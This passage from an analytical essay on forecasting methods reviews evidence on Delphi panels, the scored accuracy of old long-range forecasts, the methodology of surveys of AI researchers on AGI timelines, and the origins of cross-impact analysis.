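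Delphi also did not consistently beat other organised procedures. Its closest rival was the nominal group technique, in which people make private estimates, discuss them in person and then estimate privately again. The nominal group technique did better in two studies, Delphi did better in one, and three found no notable difference. Rowe and Wright still preferred Delphi because it is cheap and the panellists don't have to meet. The evidence suggests that some structure usually helps a group, but it does not show that Delphi's structure is better than others.

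Most of these experiments also tested a reduced version of the method. Researchers typically used students, asked them almanac questions and gave them only averages as feedback. Rowe and Wright compared this to entering a Pekinese in a race to find out whether dogs are faster than cats. A full Delphi study with real experts might do better, but that possibility only makes Delphi's value uncertain and isn't evidence in its favour.

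The experiments do help to assess the charge of group pressure. In two studies, panellists who received feedback did no better than people who just answered the same questions again, and sometimes did worse. In 1996 Rowe and Wright compared three conditions: answering again with no feedback, seeing the group's average, and seeing other people's reasons without the average. The people who saw reasons changed their answers less than the others, but their accuracy improved most. When they changed an answer, they tended to move towards the truth.

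This differs from Dalkey's small experiment, in which reasons had added nothing, and offers some support for Helmer's original hope that experts would learn from one another's arguments. A panel under pressure can still become more accurate, since the less accurate people change their answers most, as Dalkey observed and the 1996 experiment confirmed. The result still depends on who is on the panel and what they know. Sackman's charge therefore remains strong against studies that send back only a median and present the narrower range as evidence of knowledge, but it is much weaker against studies in which the panellists exchange reasons and the organiser lets them go on disagreeing.

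## How accurate were the old long-range forecasts?

Sackman complained in 1974 that nobody could measure the accuracy of most Delphi forecasts. By the early 2000s, many of the dates in the old studies had passed, and several researchers tried to measure their accuracy anyway. Most of them counted between a third and a half of the forecasts as correct. One pair, who studied forecasts of military technology, counted at least three-quarters. The percentages are hard to compare because each group chose its own texts and set its own rules for what counted as correct.

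### A hundred inventions for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, one of the most famous books in postwar futures studies. It listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely in the last third of the century. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) interpreted Albright's results for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far it could rely on long-range forecasts.

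Albright asked eight people with scientific backgrounds to rate each forecast independently from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A rating of 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and 3 meant the event had not happened yet. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate. The judges gave some of their best ratings to the pervasive use of computers in business and to satellite broadcasts received at home. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were rated near the bottom.

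This rule was so strict that a forecast failed if seven judges gave it 2 and the eighth gave it 3. The scale also combined two questions, whether the event had happened and whether predicting it was impressive, so a judge had no obvious rating for a forecast that came true but was unimpressive.

Kahn and Wiener did not give a probability for each of their 100 innovations. They wrote that one could find a responsible person to argue that each was very likely before 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser took this to mean that they expected 90–95 of the innovations to happen. His best evidence is their separate list of 25 "less likely" developments, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so every item on the main list should have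 been above 83%.

Suppose they gave each item a probability of 0.9 and 45% came true. Their average Brier score would be

(0.9 − 0.45)² + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.45,

much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 0.5. They would have needed 70 successes just to match that. Muehlhauser also considered a milder reading, on which "a great likelihood" meant as little as 65%. The score would then be 0.29, which is still worse than 0.25. Kahn and Wiener did say that their book was no attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, but it is hard to read a list of "very likely" innovations in any other way.

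### One rule for 435 forecasts

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied a single rule to a larger collection of forecasts. Open Philanthropy commissioned the study and chose the documents. Carie Mullins and her colleagues at Bryce Space and Technology, a consulting firm, took 769 forecasts from 16 of them, including *The Year 2000*, *The Limits to Growth* and RAND's 1964 Delphi study. Each forecast was for at least ten years ahead. They found enough evidence to judge 435.

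The team counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000, for example, succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If the forecasters had given a range of dates, the team used that range instead. Overall, 152 forecasts (35%) succeeded. Population forecasts succeeded most often, at 41%, and economic forecasts least often, at 18%.

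| Method | Forecasts judged | Succeeded | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Judging trends without measurements | 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Computer and economic models | 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 1 |

The remaining 15 forecasts used other methods, and are too few to support any conclusion.

The success rates in the table may reflect the subjects and the people involved as much as the methods. Nearly all the expert forecasts, which scored poorly, came from the 1964 RAND study. All the forecasts in the second row came from one NASA report on space technology, a field in which NASA made many of the decisions itself.

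Mullins's conclusion that every method was better than guessing goes too far. The team estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, and the experts succeeded less often than that. The team tested only whether each method was significantly worse than guessing. There were too few expert forecasts to show that they were worse, and failing to show this is not evidence that they were better.

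She also concluded that accuracy did not depend on how far ahead people were looking. But her rule allowed much larger errors on longer forecasts. If t is the length of a forecast in years, the permitted period is 1 + 0.6t years long, which gives seven years for a ten-year forecast and 19 for a 30-year one. The team's model of a guess treated every year in a 59-year span as equally likely, so the chance that a guess would succeed is

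(1 + 0.6t) ÷ 59.

| Length of forecast | Succeeded | Chance that a guess would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 33% | 17% (for 15 years) |
| More than 20 years | 36% | 32% (for 30 years) |

By this standard, the ten-year forecasts were almost three times as successful as guesses, while the longest were hardly better. The span of 59 years is arbitrary, and a longer one would lower all the figures in the last column without changing their order. The comparison also fits the firm's earlier research on technology, which had found that forecasts of more than ten years were less accurate than shorter ones.

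### Weapons and science fiction writers

Military forecasters appear to have done much better. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) checked forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020, including missiles, guns, electronic warfare and unmanned systems. A later summary, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), put the accuracy of those forecasts at 76% or better, depending on how accuracy is defined.

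The subject of the forecasts may explain part of this result. Alexander Kott wrote in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, that a major weapons programme commonly takes about two decades to go from concept to first operational use. The basic science before that takes another ten years or more. A well-informed writer in the 1990s could therefore see some of the equipment of 2020 already under development. RAND's panellists had no comparable programme to draw on when they predicted drugs that change personality.

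*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) examines predictions by science fiction writers, a case closer to speculation about AI. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, asked the research company Arb to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, which made it less likely that he was picking people who had become famous through lucky predictions.

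Arb ignored the fiction and searched about a third of the writers' essays, books and interviews. It marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated how far the prediction departed from what people expected at the time. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead.

| | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 23 | 129 | 19 |
| Incorrect | 29 | 148 | 41 |
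| Ambiguous or a near miss | 14 | 48 | 7 |
| Share correct, leaving out ambiguous cases | 44% | 47% | 32% |
| Share correct, counting ambiguous cases as wrong | 35% | 40% | 28% |
| Share correct among difficult predictions, leaving out ambiguous cases | 48% | 58% | 6% |

Karnofsky considered Heinlein's record bad, Clarke's fairly solid and Asimov's impressive. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. Karnofsky called the three writers' combined record "fine", but acknowledged that he had no numerical standard for this and that others might disagree.

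He also had a stake in the answer, because he had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. He thought a record like Asimov's, or even Heinlein's, was good enough to justify taking AI forecasts seriously, especially since today's forecasters put in much more work. The extra work may make their forecasts more accurate, but we can't tell that from three novelists' scores.

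### Why scorers of the same text disagree

Different people can score the same text very differently. Mullins's team counted only about one in six of the 1964 RAND forecasts it judged as correct, and was much harsher than Bauman. Much of the difference arises because Mullins required the date to be about right and Bauman seldom did.

Whether a precise forecast counts as correct can depend on the scoring rule. In 1972, forecasters expected the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air to reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The concentration was about 370 that year and reached 380 around 2005. The forecast fails if the exact year is required, but it passes under Mullins's rule, which allows an error of about eight years. Most readers would probably consider it a good forecast.

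Vague wording leaves scorers much more freedom. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how accurate they had to be. Mullins's team needed at least moderate interpretation for 41% of the forecasts it judged. Albright's judges agreed most about plainly worded items and least about items such as new techniques for keeping physically fit.

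Sometimes a scorer can't tell what the forecaster meant. The 1964 study predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had fitted this description since 1942. Mullins's team suspected it had misunderstood the forecast but still recorded an error of 42 years, then excluded the item from its main statistics as an outlier.

Scorers may not agree on which sentences are predictions. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave language models one of the Asimov articles that Arb had used. One model found between six and 17 predictions in it, depending on the run. A steadier model found matches for ten of the 14 predictions Arb had identified, and gave seven of those ten the same score as Arb. It was generally harsher than Arb. Spicer had already adjusted its instructions to bring its scores closer to Arb's, so two independent scorers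 would probably agree less often.

### Is the record good enough to learn from?

Muehlhauser looked for studies like these and commissioned one of them, but concluded in 2019 that they revealed little about how feasible long-range forecasting is. One problem was vague wording. Another was that most forecasters had given no probabilities, and a 50% success rate means something quite different if they were 50% sure than if they were 90% sure.

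Scorers usually had no baseline either. An author can score highly by predicting easy things, so a scorer needs to know what ordinary educated people would have said at the time, or what a simple extension of past trends would have given. Muehlhauser did not find Mullins's model of a random guess a convincing substitute. Few of the old studies included a plan to check the answers, so forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. Because nobody had tried different methods on the same questions under controlled conditions, a scorer could not tell whether a good result came from the method. Muehlhauser thought Philip Tetlock's studies of expert judgement came closest to a fair test, but few of their ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock reported his results.

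These objections apply to pessimists as well as to Karnofsky. Neither a list of failed prophecies nor a list of Asimov's successes shows whether long-range forecasting can work. But the objections do much less to weaken the charge that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. Testing that charge requires only knowing how sure the forecasters were and how often they were right. It doesn't require measuring how hard the questions were, because forecasters facing hard questions should have been less sure. Karnofsky agreed that past forecasters had been overconfident, but thought they could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true.

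Long-range forecasts were often wrong, and by the mid-1970s Olaf Helmer had noticed some disenchantment with them. In *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* (1977), he replied that critics were judging them by the wrong standard. People could avoid some uncertainty about the future by making better use of what they already know, but the rest is genuine because nobody yet has the information that would remove it. Helmer argued that a useful forecast reduces the avoidable uncertainty and shows planners how much genuine uncertainty remains, so that they can prepare for more than one outcome.

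Helmer gave the example of a landowner who grows trees for profit and has to choose between lumber, wood pulp and other uses decades before the harvest. The landowner must make some assumption about the demand for wooden houses and newsprint. A forecast only slightly better than the landowner's own guess may still be worth having.

This is a reasonable defence of forecasts that state their uncertainty honestly, but it makes overconfidence a very serious fault. If a forecaster says 90% when the evidence supports only 50%, a planner may drop a contingency plan it turns out to need. Helmer's defence therefore depends on good calibration, which he claimed Delphi had. He cited a 1970 article by Robert Ament, who had found that about 60% of the events to which Delphi panels had given a 60% chance had happened by the time of his survey. But Ament was comparing studies from 1964 and 1969, so he could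 only have checked forecasts for the first few years, and his result could not show whether the panels were calibrated about the 1980s or 2000.

### Too early or too late?

Mullins found that long-term forecasts were equally likely to be too early and too late. This finding covers only events that had happened, because a forecast's error in years can't be measured until the event occurs. Her main analysis included 58 expert forecasts, but only 19 had a date of occurrence. Those 19 events happened about six years sooner than predicted on average, which makes the experts look too cautious. That average excludes the other 39 forecasts, including any whose events had still not happened decades later.

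A different calculation from the same data avoids this problem. The RAND panels gave each event an even chance of occurring by its median date, so if they were well calibrated, about half the events should have occurred by those dates. Even by 2018, Mullins's team had found a date of occurrence for only 22 of the 61 expert forecasts, or 36%. The team judged only the forecasts it could check, so the true share may differ somewhat. Still, this suggests that the panels generally expected events too early, although their dates in the bazooka and population forecasts were too late.

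Some later technological forecasts had the same fault. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published predictions for 2009 and 2019. According to Karnofsky, reviewers found about as many true as false predictions for 2009, but almost three times as many false as true ones for 2019.

The best-known early forecasts of AI were also too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. These predictions are famous partly because they failed, so they can't show how accurate AI researchers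 were in general.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala did a more systematic study in 2012, using 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and current predictions looked much like older ones that had already failed. Because human-level AI had not arrived, Armstrong and Sotala could compare only the predicted dates, so they did not show that experts and non-experts were equally accurate.

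In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues agreed that most earlier attempts had not been very effective and suggested that the targets had been too vague. Their main exception was again chess. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the trend and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the human champion in 1997. They had a much easier task than Simon and Newell because they were looking only two years ahead and had 30 years of ratings, a kind of measurement nobody had for general intelligence.

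## Do surveys of AI experts repeat Delphi's faults?

A survey of AI researchers is roughly a Delphi exercise that stops after the first questionnaire. The experts answer anonymously and the organiser combines their answers, but they never see one another's responses or revise their own. This removes the group pressure that Sackman blamed for the agreement among Delphi panelists, but doesn't address his complaints about vague questions, hurried answers and experts with no special skill at forecasting.

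### From a lecture audience to 20,000 invitations

AI researchers have been polled about the future for almost as long as their field has existed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a poll at the 1950s Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, and one by the British researcher Donald Michie after a lecture in 1972. Michie's questions, like those in most later surveys, were about machine intelligence in general.

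Surveys became frequent after 2006, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted 12 major ones by 2020. Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, or "never". The median answer for a 50% chance was 2040.

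That date varied a good deal between groups. People from a conference on AGI gave a median of 2040. The other three groups, which included some of the most cited researchers in AI, gave medians of 2048 or 2050. The mean for all respondents was 2081, because some people chose dates centuries away and nobody could choose a date in the past.

AI Impacts ran its first survey in 2016 and repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its definition of HLMI, which covers every task, is stricter, so its later dates don't mean that researchers had become more doubtful. It has kept its questions nearly identical, so its surveys can be compared with one another. A separate team changed the definition for a follow-up in 2019, and AI Impacts pointed out this problem in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

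Researchers answered the fourth survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the forecast date for HLMI had moved to 2042.

| Survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance that machines could do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2136 | About 75 years |
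| 2022 | 2059 (2060 in a later analysis) | 2164 | About 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The expected wait for HLMI was 45 years in the first AI Impacts survey and 18 years in the latest, eight years later. An 18-year wait resembles many of the older predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected, but the date expected in the AI Impacts surveys has moved earlier over time instead of receding.

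The answers were 21 months old when they appeared, a long delay given that the expected date had moved by 12 or 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same experts repeatedly, using new sets of questions. It also surveys superforecasters, who were chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and the public. According to Insider.gr's Greek summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the forecasts are specific and measurable, and the institute checks their accuracy over time.

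In April and May 2026, LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Under the institute's standard, AGI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If most of the panel did come to agree, the median expert expected agreement by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

These dates come with a condition, so they are not directly comparable with 2042. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at

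0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%.

The same expert's even-chance date would therefore be later than 2050.

### Who answers

RAND drew heavily on its own staff in 1964, a problem AI Impacts avoids by defining its population in advance. For its first two surveys, it wrote to researchers who had recently published at two machine learning conferences, and since 2023 it has used six conferences and journals. It sent the fourth survey to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of the recipients replied. Portfolio reports that 1,580 responses remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

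The 90% who did not reply might think differently. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, written before the latest results came out, describes how the organisation tries to limit this problem. The invitation mentions only the future of AI progress, so people worried about catastrophe have no obvious reason to reply more often. AI Impacts pays respondents $50 and sends many reminders to those who haven't replied. In 2023, when 15% took part, it also looked up the characteristics of many who had not. Women were about two-thirds as likely to reply as the average person. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely, and they expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than others, so a complete sample might have given an earlier date.

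These checks are far more thorough than any the early Delphi organisers reported. But they can't detect a difference of opinion between respondents and non-respondents that is unrelated to the characteristics AI Impacts looked up, and with a response rate of 10%, such a difference could easily exist.

The list of conferences has also become a poorer guide to who the experts are. The leading AI companies now publish less of their research, so their staff are probably under-represented, as the survey's organisers acknowledge. Those staff may expect much faster progress. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and employees of Anthropic, one of these companies. Of the employees, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the employees thought AI would be able to do at least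 80% of their current work by then.

This comparison suggests that surveying more company researchers would produce an earlier forecast for HLMI, but it doesn't show how much earlier, because Sacher and colleagues did not survey academics. Anthropic's employees may know more about what is coming, but they also work for a company whose prospects depend on rapid progress. Members of Delphi panels often had a similar interest in the success of their own fields.

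### Unclear targets

The last column of the table above shows the most serious problem with the AI Impacts forecasts. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, since an occupation consists of tasks. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in the latest survey it is 56 years later.

Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts asks whether occupations could be automated, and tells respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. According to Portfolio, the organisers don't know why the gap is so large, but suggest that definitions and wording explain part of it. AI Impacts assigns most of its questions at random, so differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the gap.

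At least one of the two dates must therefore be a poor guide to what researchers believe, and the survey doesn't show which. People who quote only 2042 are choosing the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question.

Even a detailed definition may not settle whether AGI has arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a small poll of 103 AI researchers that Cybernews conducted in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. The respondents were looking at the same AI systems, but 22.3% thought AGI already existed, while 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible.

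LEAP's AGI question resolves when most panellists agree that AGI exists, which at least gives a clear answer. Joseph Martino planned a similar check of old Delphi forecasts, and Sackman's objection to "opinion validated by opinion" applies to LEAP too. An expert answering the question has to forecast both what AI will be able to do and how colleagues will judge it.

### The effect of wording

AI Impacts tests some of its wording by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. One group receives fixed probabilities and names the year by which HLMI is that likely to exist. Another receives fixed dates and gives the probability that HLMI will exist by then. Both versions are about the same belief, yet Sarma and colleagues report that differences in framing can move the predicted date by 10 to 15 years.

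Delphi's organisers could not have measured the effect of wording because everyone on a panel saw the same questions. Gordon and Helmer also reworded some questions between rounds, so they couldn't separate the effect of new wording from that of feedback. Randomly assigning people to different wordings isolates the effect of wording, but it can't establish which version gets closer to people's real beliefs or to the truth.

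The move from 2047 to 2042 is smaller than the framing effect. It may still be a real change in opinion, because AI Impacts uses the same mixture of wordings each time, so any bias should affect both surveys similarly. The surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers' timelines have shortened than they are of any particular date.

Wording has an even larger effect on estimates of very unlikely events. AI Impacts cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which some participants first saw examples of small risks, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of human extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of other participants. AI Impacts replies that, as far as it knows, nobody has replicated this result, and that people who mean a tiny fraction of 1% would be more likely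 to enter 0% or 1% than 5%. This is a reasonable defence of its own figures, but repeating the experiment even once would provide better evidence.

The form of a question also affects which worries researchers report. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had criticised the wording of this question in the previous survey. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes another study, in which more than 4,000 researchers wrote down their concerns in their own words. A team classified the answers by hand and found that only 3% gave existential risk as their main concern.

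The two results are compatible, since a person can believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something already happening. But a reader who saw only one result would get a very different impression of the profession.

Analysts then have to turn the answers into a single date. Each respondent gives three years, each paired with a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst fits a continuous curve to each respondent's answers and then combines the curves, and that both steps require judgement.

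Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 90%, 30% and 30%. An analyst who averages these probabilities gets 50% and will report 2042 as the group's even-chance date. An analyst who uses the median gets 30% and will report a later year. Neither analyst has made a mistake, but two of the three researchers think HLMI by 2042 is unlikely.

### A quarter of an hour and no second round

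Respondents spend about 15 minutes on the AI Impacts survey. Each sees only some of the questions, which is an improvement on the 207 items that Bell Canada's panellists had to answer within an hour. AI Impacts also tests its questions on volunteers, who explain aloud what they think each one means. Even so, researchers can give only first impressions of the future of AI in that time. AI Impacts agrees that the results are rough estimates and recommends more careful analysis of the problems they point to.

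The missing rounds might have helped, because an organiser could show respondents the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and for full automation side by side, and ask them to explain the gap or change an answer. Gordon and Helmer did something similar with their 1964 questions. AI Impacts asks a random subset of respondents for written answers, but it doesn't send their arguments to the others.

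On the other hand, a survey without feedback avoids the overconvergence that Dalkey and Brown measured, and leaves the disagreement visible. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Hanania notes that the middle half of the December 2024 answers on extinction ran from 1% to 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. It is better to know about this disagreement than to have a panel suppress it, though it is uncomfortable for anyone who wants a single number.

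AI Impacts has therefore given up a method that might have improved its forecasts, but has also avoided Delphi's false consensus. The best compromise is probably to send respondents one another's reasons without the median forecast, which did best in Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment. Doing this with thousands of respondents would be expensive, but a few dozen would be enough for a trial.

Anonymity remains a weakness. Because AI Impacts reports group results, readers can't tell which researchers forecast well, and no individual has a reputation at stake. But LEAP's organisers follow the same people from one set of questions to the next, so they could give more weight to the accurate forecasters once enough questions have resolved.

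### The forecasts that have come due

Nobody can yet check the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence, but AI Impacts also asks about smaller achievements. In 2016 the researchers it surveyed gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at translating languages by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026. Machine translation was good enough by 2024 that the first forecast looks about right. Chatbots could write respectable school essays by the end of 2022, so the second was more than three years too late.

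*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave several achievements at least an even chance by 2028. These included building a payment-processing website, writing a song that listeners could mistake for a popular musician's and fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further for a particular purpose). AI agents now do a good deal of ordinary programming, so the website and the fine-tuning are probably feasible already. The song is harder to judge because the answer depends on which listeners AI has to fool.

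We can learn little about the researchers' calibration from these early successes. A forecast of 50% gets the same Brier score whatever happens. Scoring achievements as they occur also introduces a bias, because in 2026 the only forecasts for 2028 that can be scored are those that came true early. Mullins's average for RAND's experts had a similar flaw. A fair score must include the failures, which can't be counted until 2028.

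LEAP's short-range questions are more informative because they have numerical answers. One concerned LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult problems from programming contests. The median forecast was that the best AI system would solve 14% of them, but the best one solved 33%.

One large miss doesn't prove that the experts were badly calibrated. If a panel's medians are well calibrated, about half the results should fall above them. A proper test would also compare the results with each expert's range. The Forecasting Research Institute has nevertheless concluded from recent test results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If it is right, these experts are making the opposite mistake from the 1964 panels, which generally expected events too early.

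The public's forecasts may be less accurate than the experts'. Portfolio reports that ordinary respondents expected less progress than LEAP's experts on 71% of the forecasts. Experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. People who know more about AI seem to expect faster progress, but so do people with a financial interest in it. Separating the effects of knowledge and financial interest will require checking the forecasts against what happens.

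Experts who underestimate AI's test scores may still be right about when AGI will arrive, or may even expect it too soon. Programming contests have clear rules and quick feedback, which make them easier for AI to learn than most human work. LEAP's early results are good evidence of how well experts predict test scores, but much weaker evidence of how accurate their forecasts for 2050 are.

### Delphi studies of AI

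Some researchers still use Delphi itself on AI, mostly for purposes other than predicting dates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used it to decide what AI forecasters should study. They invited 32 experts, most of whom had worked in economics, technology forecasting or AI forecasting. Fifteen answered four open questions, and 12 of these then rated the resulting research topics and methods for importance and feasibility. The priorities included finding ways to check forecasts that have only partly resolved and making forecasts more useful for decisions.

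The participants could comment on a summary of the first answers, but they had no further round in which to revise their ratings after seeing everyone else's. The organisers also listed the topics by how much interest they thought the group had shown in them, which may have influenced the ratings. A study like this can show what a dozen specialists consider worth doing, but it makes no prediction that anyone could score.

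The Millennium Project's Delphi study of AGI governance has documented roots in postwar futures studies. Theodore Gordon, Helmer's co-author in 1964, helped found the Project, an international network of futurists, in the 1990s. He also helped develop the online version of Delphi it uses, in which participants see the group's current answers and can change their own at any time. The network asked participants to rate possible rules and institutions for governing AGI. Their ratings and comments can show which proposals they support and why, but not that a proposal would work. Participants who see a running average may also feel the pressure to conform that worried Sackman.

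Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and "strongly recommended" Delphi to AI developers too, for estimating how likely a catastrophe is. They value it for combining different viewpoints and letting people take part anonymously. Anonymity could be particularly useful inside a company, where a junior engineer may not want to tell a manager that a product is dangerous. But if the company puts only its own staff on the panel, it will repeat the mistake of the asbestos panel that Sackman criticised. Koessler and Schuett don't expect Delphi to be enough, and say companies should also test their AI systems directly for dangerous abilities.

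*An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (Bertolotti and Mari, 2025) had no human panellists. A small OpenAI language model simulated all the experts and the organiser. A program gave each simulated expert a random nationality, education and professional background. Over five rounds, the experts answered open questions and rated statements from 1 to 5, and the organiser used their answers to write new questions. The results were general themes, such as the importance of regulation and of tension between countries, with no dates or probabilities to check later.

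Bertolotti and Mari point out that these panellists don't get tired or drop out. They also consider the pressure to follow the majority negligible, since the panellists don't differ in strength of personality. But human panels are useful because their members know different things, and here every answer came from the same model with the same training. Assigning it a new nationality doesn't give it new information. Bertolotti and Mari acknowledge that it is difficult to get varied knowledge this way, and they don't claim that the model matches human experts. They ran the exercise three times to see whether the results were similar. Similar results wouldn't show that the answers were accurate, since McGregor's misinformed respondents agreed closely on a figure several times too high.

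## What became of cross-impact analysis?

A Delphi panel forecasts each event separately, even when one would obviously affect another. The 1964 automation panel gave separate dates for a machine that could pass IQ tests and the displacement of a quarter of the workforce. A planner can't work out from two such forecasts how likely it is that both events will happen. If each has a 50% chance, the chance of both is 25% if they are unrelated, zero if they rule each other out, and 50% if they always occur together.

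Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, who had run the 1964 study, began working on this problem in 1966. Their solution was cross-impact analysis, which estimates how each event, if it occurred, would change the probability of the others.

### A game for an aluminium company

Cross-impact analysis first appeared in a game called *Future*. Gordon (1994) recalled in *Cross-Impact Method* that Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company had thousands of copies made as promotional gifts. He placed the game in the mid-1960s, while Andersson (2018), in *Future of the World*, dates it to 1969 and names Hans Goldschmidt as a third inventor.

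Each card described an event and gave its probability, which was largely Gordon and Helmer's own judgement. Players rolled a 20-sided die marked with probabilities, and the event happened if the roll was no higher than the probability on the card. (Gordon's account states this rule in reverse, which would have made likely events rare.) When an event happened, the players turned the card over to see its effects on other events, which might be to raise the probability of event 12 by 10% and lower that of event 53 by 15%. By the end, the events that had happened made up a scenario.

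Players could also invest in an event they wanted, as a government or company might pay for research. Sometimes the best strategy was to invest in a different event that would make the desired one more likely.

### The 1968 procedure

In 1968 Gordon and a co-author, Hayward, programmed a computer at the University of California, Los Angeles, to play the game many times. Schindler (1979), in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, describes the procedure:

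1. The analysts list the events and estimate when each might happen and how likely it is by a chosen date.
2. For every pair, they judge whether the first event would help or hinder the second, and how strongly. These judgements fill a matrix.
3. The computer picks an event at random, although events that must precede others go first. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the event happens if the number is below its probability.
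4. If the event happens, the computer adjusts the probabilities of the events still undecided. If it doesn't, they stay the same.
5. The computer continues until it has decided every event, then starts again. After 1,000 runs, the share of runs in which an event happened is its revised probability.

To adjust a probability P in step 4, Gordon and Hayward used the formula

P′ = aP² + (1 − a)P, where a = kS(t − m)/t.

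Here t is the number of years to the forecast date, m is the number of years until the event that has the effect, and S is the strength of the effect, from 0 to 1. The value of k is −1 if the event helps and +1 if it hinders. (Schindler gives these signs in reverse, but a helpful event would then lower the probability.)

Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening. If another event helps it at full strength from the start of the period, *a* is −1 and the chance rises to 36%. If the help is half as strong and comes halfway through the period, *a* is −0.25 and the chance rises only to 24%. Gordon and Hayward chose the curve partly for convenience. It leaves probabilities of 0% and 100% unchanged, and an event that happens on the forecast date has no effect.

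Gordon and Hayward tried the method on a past decision, the deployment of America's Minuteman nuclear missiles, and on the future of transport. Among the forms of transport, fast underground trains gained most from the other developments. But they had made all the estimates themselves, so the computer only worked out what their assumptions implied.

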